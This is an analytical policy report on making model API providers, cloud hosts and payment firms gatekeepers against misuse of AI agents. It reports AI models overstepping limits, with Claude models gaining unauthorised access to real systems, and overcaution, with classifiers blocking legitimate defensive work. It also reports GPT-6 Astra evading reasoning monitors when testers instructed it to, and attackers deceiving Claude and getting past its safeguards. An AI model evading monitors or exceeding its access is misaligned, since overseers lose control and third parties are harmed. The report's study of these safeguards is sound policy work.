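Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks only some users to prove who they are. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine safety checks. The user must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anyone verifying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed what share of users it checks. Privacy advocates object to AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of people as a condition of service.

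*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, explains why checking everyone would be difficult. Proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI started with training, where a seller of computing power deals with a few large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, involves a huge number of small requests, many generated by software.

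A model API provider that had to check every customer thoroughly would raise its prices or drop its small customers, much as banks dropped money-transfer firms. If each check cost $50, it would use up ten months of revenue from a hobbyist who spends $5 a month on API calls. A seller with a $50 million training contract would hardly notice the same cost.

A provider also learns less from verifying a customer's name when it sells inference. The customer is often a company that has built an app on the model, and the requests come from that company's users, whom the provider doesn't know. One person can also spread requests over many accounts, and criminals can use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders who stole a victim's API keys, the codes that let its software call a model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack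 other organisations.

When a provider knows too little about its customers, a legal order can force it to refuse all of them. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. If a law restricts access based on a fact about the customer, such as nationality, it has to give providers time to collect that information.

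### Vetting users for the riskiest abilities

Providers can reserve thorough checks for people who want dangerous capabilities. In April 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* that OpenAI was shifting from restricting what its models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is open to the public, and as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and goes to a small group of vetted defenders. Google also keeps its most capable hacking configurations behind a separate access tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

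OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers above ordinary access. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models carried out a set of advanced hacking requests at each level of access.

| Access | Who can get it | What it offers | Advanced hacking requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with normal safeguards | 1.5% |
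| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions | Models trained for security testing | 95.0% |

An individual who applies for Blue must pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to sign in. OpenAI also forbids Daybreak users to resell their access or build it into products for others. These rules ensure that the person using the model is the one who passed the check, which ordinary API access cannot guarantee.

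The gap between Blue and Red disadvantages independent professionals. A self-employed tester hired by a company to attack its own network cannot normally apply for Red, and on the requests in OpenAI's test she fares little better than an anonymous user. However, OpenAI chose those requests from the most sensitive kinds of work, so the figures are weak evidence about routine defence, where Blue removes a layer of screening.

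### Screening requests and answers

Providers screen conversations with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests it considered probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention, And Vendor Risk* cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5% of sessions.

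If a provider intervened in 5% of sessions, a million sessions would produce 50,000 interventions. Nearly all of them would presumably affect honest users, but getting an answer from a weaker model does most people little harm.

Screening is a greater burden for people who defend computers for a living. Many of them face high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and OpenAI concedes that its screening can "block legitimate defensive work". Neither source gives the number of lawful requests refused. Hugging Face had the same problem when it tried to analyse the attack on its systems.

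The export controls on Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed its safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their method more than 99% of the time, accepting that it would also interrupt routine programming more often. Anthropic also found that several less capable models, including a competitor's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, though it had an obvious interest in that result. If the finding is right, honest programmers now face more refusals even though attackers could use other models to find the same flaws.

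According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model can refuse a wider range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use for harmful behaviour that nobody requested, which could protect users as well as third parties. But the company found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the previous model did, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. A law requiring providers to monitor a model's reasoning might therefore become less useful as models improve.

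There is some evidence that strong safeguards deter misuse. Anthropic's report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 covers hacking, fraud, surveillance and four other areas, but only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That case involved distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers. This evidence is limited because Fable 5 came out only in June and was offline for almost three weeks, and the report describes only notable cases that Anthropic detected. The other cases involved the company's other models, so a duty that covered only the most powerful model would have missed them.

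### Linking accounts and keeping logs

A classifier that examines one conversation at a time can miss an operation divided among many accounts. To find such operations, a provider has to store and compare conversations. Anthropic began keeping its customers' traffic for 30 days when it released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many companies found this hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. Some of them handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see, and they must tell their own customers about every new firm that stores their data.

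Anthropic then designed a system in which the logs stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff review it. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 without data retention until the system was ready. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

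This arrangement works well when the customer is the likely victim, such as a bank whose API key has been stolen, but badly when the customer is the culprit or a dishonest employee receives the warnings. It could also defeat the protocol for tracing an agent through its provider's logs, because the customer decides how long to keep them. A law could set a minimum retention period and require the customer to preserve logs once an investigator asks.

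The episode is also evidence for having a law. Anthropic considered 30 days of logs necessary for safety but changed its policy after customers objected. A provider that insists on keeping logs risks losing business to one that does not, and a law that applied to both would remove that disadvantage.

### Suspending accounts and warning victims

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators found. Users can appeal a ban. The number of bans does not show how many were mistakes. A law could require providers to publish how many bans they reverse, as the EU already requires of social media platforms.

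The best-documented case is the espionage campaign run through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. It deceived the model about who was using it and the purpose of the work. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80–90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

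Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It made the case public on 13 November. The announcement does not include the signal that first raised suspicion or the date the attacks began, so it does not show how long the campaign lasted. An agent that can make several requests per second can do a lot in ten days, although some of the accounts lost access sooner.

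The case shows that a provider can connect attacks when each victim sees only the one on its own network. Anthropic could link about thirty targets and warn organisations that might not have known about the attacks. The phrase "as appropriate" left the decision to warn with Anthropic, but a law could require warnings by a deadline. Closing the accounts did not put anyone in prison or stop the method from spreading. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method used by every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

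### The intrusion into Mexican government bodies

Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign itself, but an outside security company, Gambit Security, uncovered the intrusion into Mexican government bodies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of … records* reports Gambit's later finding that a small group broke into nine agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and took tax, vehicle and property records. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), based on Gambit's first account, describes a single unknown user and about a month of activity. Gambit had come across publicly accessible evidence, including long conversations with Claude. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts.

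The attackers divided the work between two providers. Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen material and produced 2,597 reports on 305 servers, which the attackers then gave to Claude. Anthropic therefore had records of the break-in, and OpenAI had records of the file analysis. Summarising tax records is routine work for an accountant or a government contractor, so OpenAI would have struggled to recognise it as part of a crime without knowing where the files came from.

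The companies' accounts differ. OpenAI said it had identified attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply, while Gambit counted thousands of completed reports. Both could be true if the model refused requests that were openly about hacking but accepted requests to write the reports. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied one. Gambit also had a commercial reason to seek publicity, since it published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But both providers banned accounts over the case, which supports the main part of Gambit's account.

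Claude refused some requests and questioned whether the user had permission, but the attackers got around its safeguards in about 40 minutes. Anthropic's systems had therefore handled a series of refused requests from the same account. A pharmacist who turned away a forged prescription would be suspicious if the same customer returned an hour later with another. Similarly, a provider could have a person review any account after several serious refusals, which might have stopped this intrusion weeks earlier.

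### What the law already requires

The EU AI Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as safety components of regulated products and systems intended for listed fields like education. An agent sold for office work will usually not count as high-risk, even if a fraudster buys it. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

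The Act's separate duties for providers of models with systemic risk address misuse more directly. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail and calls for extensive measures against misuse. Neither the duties nor the code includes a general requirement to verify customers.

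Critics argue that these rules suit a finished product better than an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, whereas an agent can act and adapt after release. Regulators who check only periodically can do little to intervene while an agent is running. National authorities and the EU's AI Office also share enforcement, which can slow it down.

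Ansari adds that the threshold counts only the computing power used in training. A developer can stay below the threshold by training a smaller model, then let that model make more attempts or reason for longer on each task, which may bring it close to a larger model's ability. He still considers the threshold useful as a first filter.

US federal law adds less. The government has revoked an earlier order that required developers to report very large training runs. An executive order of 2 June 2026 established a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part, to give government testers early access to its models and to report significant misuse. It wants the industry to adopt a common standard, which it describes as voluntary, but it also wants strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. The export controls on Fable 5 show that the government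 can already force a provider to cut off customers overnight, but such an order is a blunt way to deal with misuse. After *Cox* and *Taamneh*, victims' lawsuits are unlikely to make up for the limited federal rules.

### When the provider is the wrongdoer

A provider that runs an agent itself is the operator and bears primary liability. OpenAI was in that position in the Hugging Face intrusion. It has since isolated its most capable models more strictly and now monitors everything they do inside the company. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Whoever ran those agents was responsible for supervising them, and good checks on paying customers would be no defence. A safe harbour for gatekeepers should therefore cover only what customers do.

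The line is less clear when a provider sells a complete agent. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic supplied both the model and the program that carried out the model's instructions, but the attackers intended the harm and Anthropic was still a third party. If the same product deleted a customer's files while carrying out an ordinary request, the customer would be complaining about a defective product, and gatekeeper rules would have little relevance.

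### The checklist applied to providers

| Question | Answer for a model API provider |
|---|---|
| Which operators would a duty stop? | Careless ones, and criminals who depend on hosted models; state-backed groups would lose accounts but rarely face a court |
| Who is harmed, and how badly? | Often strangers, sometimes millions of them |
| What does the firm lose or earn from misuse? | It risks its reputation, but strict monitoring also puts off large customers |
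| Where can a refused operator go? | To another provider, or to an open-weight model |
| Can the firm recognise misuse? | Often for hacking; less often for fraud, which may depend on facts outside the conversation |
| What could it do if it tried? | Refuse, use a weaker model, pause or suspend; giving up its logs weakens this power |
| Could the police do better? | Not at stopping an agent within hours, though only they can arrest its operator |
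| Which lawful customers would suffer? | Security researchers, and small customers if every account needed a full check |
| Would a penalty matter? | Yes for the largest providers, less for small ones with few assets |
| Would it conflict with existing duties? | Longer log retention conflicts with customers' duties of confidentiality |

Lawmakers should make model API providers gatekeepers against hacking by agents, because providers can often see the instructions and one decision can protect every target at once. The case is weaker for frauds such as the flat scam, where the conversation may look honest. In those cases, the provider's main duty should be to respond quickly when a victim, a bank or the police complains.

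Providers should require full identity checks for access to dangerous capabilities and for accounts that have already raised suspicion. For everyone else, the money would be better spent on keeping logs, linking accounts and reviewing repeated refusals. Providers should also have to warn identifiable victims.

Such a duty would stop some operators more than others. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial service. But he concluded that they are reliable only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The ratings are a reason to extend the duty beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to companies that host open-weight models and sell access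 to them, because a criminal whom the large providers refuse will look for a host that does not check.

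## Cloud hosts as gatekeepers

A cloud host knows who pays for a server and can switch it off, but it rarely looks at what the customer runs there. How much a host can help against misuse depends on what the customer needs to rent. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, while an agent that calls a hosted model can run on an ordinary server that costs a few dollars a month.

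### Four jobs for a host

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that the companies that supply computing power for AI should help enforce AI law. They proposed four jobs:

- As securers, hosts would protect AI companies' models and data from theft.
- As record keepers, they would keep basic information about customers and how much computing power they use.
- As verifiers, they would check who a customer is and whether the work matches what the customer declared.
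- As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before training a very large model. A cloud host could ask for proof of the notification before it provides access to the chips, compare the customer's use with the declared use, and cut off a customer who had lied. Heim and colleagues compare this to the duties of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding.

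The security job mainly protects AI companies from theft. It also helps limit misuse, because anyone who steals a model's files can run it without the developer's safeguards.

### What a host's records reveal

Hosts already collect much of the data for these jobs, because they have to bill customers and keep their machines working. The table summarises Heim and colleagues' assessment, which draws partly on interviews with hosts.

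| Data | What the host can learn | Does it already have the data? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Yes | Often |
| Type of hardware and hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the customer is training a model or running one | Yes | Yes, but the work will probably run more slowly |
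| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, more precisely | Some hosts do | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code and data | What the program does | No | Not applicable |

Billing records alone give an upper limit on the amount of computing:

number of chips × operations per second × seconds rented

A customer who rents 100 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, can perform at most 2.6 × 10²³ operations. That is well under 1% of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs. The host can tell without examining any code that this rental alone is too small for such a run, although the customer might be renting more chips elsewhere.

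Identifying the type of work is less certain. Large-scale training keeps many chips steadily busy and exchanging data but sends little traffic to the internet. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished AI jobs built on ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy. But in most such studies the researchers ran the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

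None of these records shows what the work is for. If the flat scammer and an honest letting agency both ran a model on rented chips, their power use and traffic could look the same. The host would have to read their messages to tell them apart, and hosts normally access customers' data without permission only when they need to keep the service working or the law requires it.

Confidential computing, in which the hardware shields code and data even from the host, might let a customer prove selected facts about a computing job without revealing the rest. An honest developer could use this to show that it had tested a model. But a fraudster would have no reason to offer such proof, and the shielding would stop the host from inspecting the fraudster's server.

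### Why the proposal misses most agents

Heim and colleagues deliberately limited their proposal to the few customers able to develop or deploy the most advanced models. This limit spares other customers the cost and intrusion, but it leaves out most agents.

The model API provider does the heavy computing for the repair shop's agent, so the shop's own server needs no AI chips and is idle most of the time. A host that scrutinized only customers who use AI chips would never examine the shop, and would also miss a fraudster's agent set up the same way.

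The proposed enforcement powers are also poorly suited to agents. Heim and colleagues give the example of disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, but they conclude that hosts cannot currently cut off a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A host can suspend the whole account instead.

A company that rents out ordinary servers can still help, because the agent's software, stored passwords and files may all be on its server. Victims can also find the host more easily than the model API provider, because attack traffic usually carries the sending server's IP address, and public registers show which company holds that address. Victims can't trace the host this way if the agent relays its commands through other services, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

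A company that rents out AI chips matters most as a gatekeeper when an operator uses them to run an open-weight model, because no model API provider is involved. The operator might need only one machine with eight chips, while a leading training run requires thousands of times as many. A duty that applied only to the largest customers would therefore miss this operator too.

Governments have more power over hosts that rent out AI chips than over those that rent out ordinary servers. The United States and its allies control the manufacture of the most advanced chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that these governments could restrict chip exports to countries that refuse to oversee their hosts, but warn that this could damage the US chip industry. Ordinary servers are much harder to control this way because companies in almost any country can buy them and rent them out.

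### The US proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would reach the small servers behind agents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and even free trials. Its main target is foreign hackers who rent American servers, then move to new ones and destroy the evidence before investigators can obtain it. An American host would have to:

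- collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses
- identify anyone who substantially controls a customer company or owns at least 25% of it
- verify these people's identities before opening an account
- keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it
- make its foreign resellers run similar checks, and drop any that fail to do so within 30 days
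- report foreign customers who train large models that could help hackers.

Hosts that broke the rule could face civil or criminal penalties. The Commerce Secretary could also order hosts to refuse or restrict service to customers from a particular country, or to a foreign person with a record of malicious use. A host with a good programme for deterring abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

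American customers would not need the full check, but the host would have to take reasonable care to confirm they were American. The rule would therefore do little about domestic fraudsters, and it would give foreign ones a reason to pose as Americans.

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that checking a new foreign account would cost $39, nearly eight months' revenue from a $5-a-month server. A host with 100 new foreign accounts a year would spend about $3,900 on the checks and at least $4,872 on annual updates to its written programme. The bureau estimated the total cost of the checks at between about $78,000 and $71.5 million a year. The range was wide largely because the bureau did not know how many companies resell servers, and it put the number of affected firms between 25 and 1,837.

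The bureau had received 21 comments on a 2021 outline of the rule. Many commenters supported record keeping, but most of those who discussed its cost expected it to be a burden. Some thought skilled attackers would evade identity checks, and others thought foreign customers would switch to foreign hosts. Several raised European and Californian privacy law. Some commenters, however, criticized exemptions, which they thought would defeat the rule's purpose. Heim and colleagues report similar criticism of identifying every foreign customer, which is one reason they preferred a narrower scheme.

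The objection about skilled attackers is right about prevention, since a criminal can use a stolen identity or, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, take over an innocent customer's rented server. Identity records can still help investigators, because even a customer who gives a false name leaves payment details and internet addresses that may match those of another account. In banking, too, there is stronger evidence that KYC and reporting help investigators than that they deter crime.

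*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the policy database AGORA, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted. The entry uses a copy of the text from March 2025. By then the government had revoked the 2023 executive order behind both the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers. The identity checks on hosts' own customers rest on a separate order from 2021. The department may since have adopted or withdrawn the proposal, so anyone who plans to rely on it would need to check its current status.

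### The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also requires checks on customers, but for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

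Before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access in 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that nobody could ship to it without a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS held that export rules did not cover providing cloud computing. The new rule aims to prevent companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

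The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16), so it takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold. Operators must add up the computing power of linked data centres, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its work among them.

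The licence requirement applies when the party sending or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time, a term export law defines broadly. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained when it proposed a similar definition in 2024 that knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and that officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. Declining to ask who owns a customer therefore does not protect a data centre. If a data centre starts serving a covered company after the chips arrive, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain one.

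The Bureau of Industry and Security had already made customer checks a condition of some chip exports. Its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, introduced case-by-case review for some chip exports to China and Macau. One condition is that the recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

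These export rules are meant to stop companies in rival countries from training and running advanced models that could support military or intelligence work. The November rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much power it uses, so it would not stop the flat scam. The scammer's ordinary server contains no controlled chips, and even if he ran an open-weight model on eight H100s, he would use about 1% of the threshold. The rule also would not restrict an American fraudster. Lawmakers could still apply the rule's definition of knowledge to misuse by agents, so that a host could not protect itself by leaving complaints unread.

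### Complaints, and hosts that ignore them

Heim and colleagues describe suspending accounts as highly feasible and already widely used. That does not show how quickly hosts respond to victims or how often they cut off the wrong customer. If a law required hosts to publish data on both, lawmakers could set deadlines based on evidence.

A cloud host can check a complaint about hacking more easily than one about fraud. The victim of a hack can give the attacking server's address and the time of the attack, and the host can check whether its traffic records match. A match doesn't prove the customer's guilt, because the customer may be testing a network with permission or may have lost control of the server. If a fraud complaint says that an agent advertised a flat its operator didn't own, the host's traffic records won't show whether that is true.

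A host should therefore first disconnect the suspicious server from the internet, save its contents and contact the customer. Deleting the server could destroy evidence. An active attack calls for a response within hours, so the 30 days that the 2024 proposal allowed for dropping a reseller would be far too long.

Some hosts attract customers by promising to ignore complaints, as the Ukrainian host with "DMCA Ignored" services did. Even victims who win in court may struggle to collect money from a host with no assets in the country where they sued. The 2024 proposal would pressure uncooperative foreign companies that resell American servers, because their American suppliers would have to drop them. It would have little effect on a host that owns its machines in a country that tolerates it.

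Requiring cloud hosts to shut down servers used in attacks has limited effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that hackers already move quickly to replacement servers, and an agent could set up the new server itself. A shutdown may still interrupt an attack long enough for the victim to change its passwords, and it is also effective against careless operators.

### The checklist and four verdicts

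| Question | Host renting ordinary servers | Host renting AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Which operators would a duty stop? | Careless ones, and criminals without a replacement ready | Those who run a downloaded model on rented chips |
| Who is harmed? | Often strangers | Often strangers |
| What does the host earn from misuse? | Very little per customer | More, which gives it a reason not to look closely |
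| Where can a refused operator go? | To another host in almost any country | To fewer hosts, or to chips of its own |
| Can the host recognise misuse? | Rarely without a complaint | It can recognise large-scale training, but not fraud |
| What could it do if it tried? | Disconnect a server or suspend the account | The same, or reduce the number of chips |
| Could the police do better? | Not at stopping an attack quickly, and they need the host's records | The same |
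| Which lawful customers would suffer? | Hobbyists and small foreign businesses | Small AI companies, if checks are slow |
| Would a penalty matter? | Yes for large hosts, less for small resellers | Usually, because the chips are valuable assets |
| Would it conflict with existing duties? | Privacy law limits what it can collect and share | The same, along with promises to protect customers' models |

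Lawmakers should require full identification for anyone who rents enough AI chips to run a capable model, even on a single machine. Identifying these customers costs little compared with the rent, and because they can run their own model, there may be no model API provider to identify them. For ordinary servers, a working payment method and contact details should be enough at first, but the host should fully identify the customer after a credible complaint.

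The case for record keeping is stronger, and it applies to both kinds of host. Hosts should keep account and payment details and a record of which customer used which internet address and when. They already collect most of this information, and investigators can use it to connect an attack to an account. Two years is a reasonable retention period. Hosts should also have to preserve a server's contents when an investigator asks.

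Both kinds of host should be required to shut down an agent when they receive a complaint with evidence they can check. They should act within hours and offer a quick appeal. Hosts should face penalties for repeatedly ignoring good evidence, but not for reasonable mistakes.

A general duty to actively monitor customers is not justified. Hosts already have to report child sexual abuse material, and they can find known images by automatically comparing files against a list, but there is no equivalent list of criminal agents. A host would have to read all its customers' files and messages to find the flat scam.

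## Payment rails as gatekeepers

The flat scammer can replace a server within minutes, but he still needs an account to receive deposits. Banks, card networks and services that handle stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar) may therefore be able to stop frauds that cloud hosts and model API providers miss. These payment companies can do much less about an operator who isn't seeking money.

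### Which misuse needs a payment

| Misuse | What the operator collects | What the operator has to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | Payments from victims | Servers, phone numbers, access to a model |
| Sale of illegal goods or services | Payments from willing buyers | The same, and perhaps stock |
| Extortion | A ransom | Servers and access to a model |
| Espionage | Usually nothing | The same |
| Sabotage and harassment | Nothing | The same |

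Payment firms have their best chance of catching misuse when money comes in. A scam victim will usually complain to her bank eventually, but someone who knowingly buys counterfeit software has no reason to complain, so an investigator has to look for the sale.

An operator's own purchases are much harder to police. A $5 payment for a server looks the same whether the customer is a spy or a student, and some operators pay nothing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked from hijacked accounts and servers, so there was no payment for a bank to refuse.

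### Three banks behind most spam

The best evidence that payment can be a point of control comes from research on email spam. When someone buys pills from a website by card, the seller's bank asks the buyer's bank for the money through a network such as Visa. To take cards, the seller therefore needs a bank willing to provide a merchant account.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. They identified the sites that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software, and placed more than 100 orders. They traced the payments for 76 purchases to only 13 banks, three of which served the sites advertised in more than 95% of the spam for these goods. That figure is a share of advertising, not sales, and it rests on the assumption that all the sites in one sales programme used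 the same banks, which the test purchases largely confirmed.

Other suppliers were concentrated too, but spammers could replace them cheaply.

| What the spammer might lose | How concentrated the suppliers were | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| A domain name | One registrar had almost 40% of the domains | Often under $1, and a few minutes |
| A web server | One host had just over 10% of the web servers | As little as $30 a month, on demand |
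| A merchant account | Three banks served over 95% of the spam | Days or weeks of checks, plus fees |

In the four months after the study, many sellers changed banks, but the researchers found only one bank they had not already seen. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could update a blacklist of these banks with a few test purchases, faster than a seller could find a new bank. In *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

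### What happened when the accounts closed

Brand owners began testing the idea in November 2011. They bought goods from suspect websites, identified the merchant accounts and complained to the card networks, which could fine the sellers' banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes over about two years and drew on data about roughly 170 complaints. In nearly every case the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

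The researchers also recorded what happened to their next purchase from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| Failed | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints drove sellers to new banks, but overall they hardly changed the chance that a purchase would fail. For counterfeit software, though, 6 of 16 purchases failed after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. For medicines, the failure rate was slightly lower after a complaint. These numbers are small, but messages on criminals' forums support them. One participant wrote in late 2011 that all the programmes selling counterfeit software had closed.

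McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One software maker pursued every programme and every new account, so a bank that took on such a seller could expect trouble almost at once. Complaints about medicines were less consistent, and the medicine trade was larger and more profitable. Losing an account hurt even sellers who found another bank, because banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and the seller could lose that money, in some cases more than $1 million.

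The sellers adapted. In 2010 they labelled almost 90% of pharmacy sales correctly, but by the last two months of the study they were disguising about 70% as sales of other goods, such as cosmetics and groceries. Two programmes that sold counterfeit software dropped the complaining company's products but kept selling counterfeits of other brands. Some pharmacies demanded photo identification to keep out investigators, which also drove away buyers. One marketer reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. McCoy (2016) later described rogue payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

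These results apply best to an agent that runs an illegal shop, because a shop has to accept card payments from many ordinary buyers for months. The flat scammer needs only a bank account, possibly someone else's, that accepts transfers for a few weeks. An agent could apply for fifty accounts in an afternoon, but it could not speed up the banks' checks.

Visa and Mastercard can expel dishonest merchants, but both have said that doing so is not their responsibility, according to BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte*. A Visa executive testified that expulsion was not worthwhile because merchants could get around it. The counterfeit-software campaign is evidence against that view, at least where somebody keeps up the pressure. But the campaign happened only because brand owners complained, which suggests that the networks' own incentives are too weak.

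### Lawful businesses that lost payment services

Governments and campaigners have used the same power against lawful trade. Under Operation Choke Point, the US Justice Department sent 60 subpoenas to banks and payment processors between February and August 2013. It chose its targets with the help of a list of "high-risk" merchants that a bank regulator had published as informal guidance. *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) lists firearms, tobacco, pornography, dating services and online gambling among the legal industries affected.

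The study found that the targeted banks cut credit to small and medium-sized firms in these industries by 10% and ended more lending relationships with them. Most of the firms borrowed as much as before from other banks, on similar terms, and the study detected no effect on their profits or investment. Only smaller firms with heavy debts ended up with somewhat less credit. The data cover loans of more than $1 million from large banks, so they cannot show how losing a card terminal affected a business such as a gun shop.

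The operation ended in 2017 after lawsuits and criticism in Congress, according to the University of Rochester. Two years later the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the regulator that had published the list, settled a case brought by payday lenders. It acknowledged that "certain employees acted in a manner inconsistent with FDIC policies" (American Banker, *FDIC, payday lenders agree to settle Choke Point lawsuit*) and promised its examiners more training (Consumer Finance Monitor, *FDIC settles Operation Choke Point lawsuit*, 2019). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2019), another bank regulator named in the suit, denied taking part in the operation.

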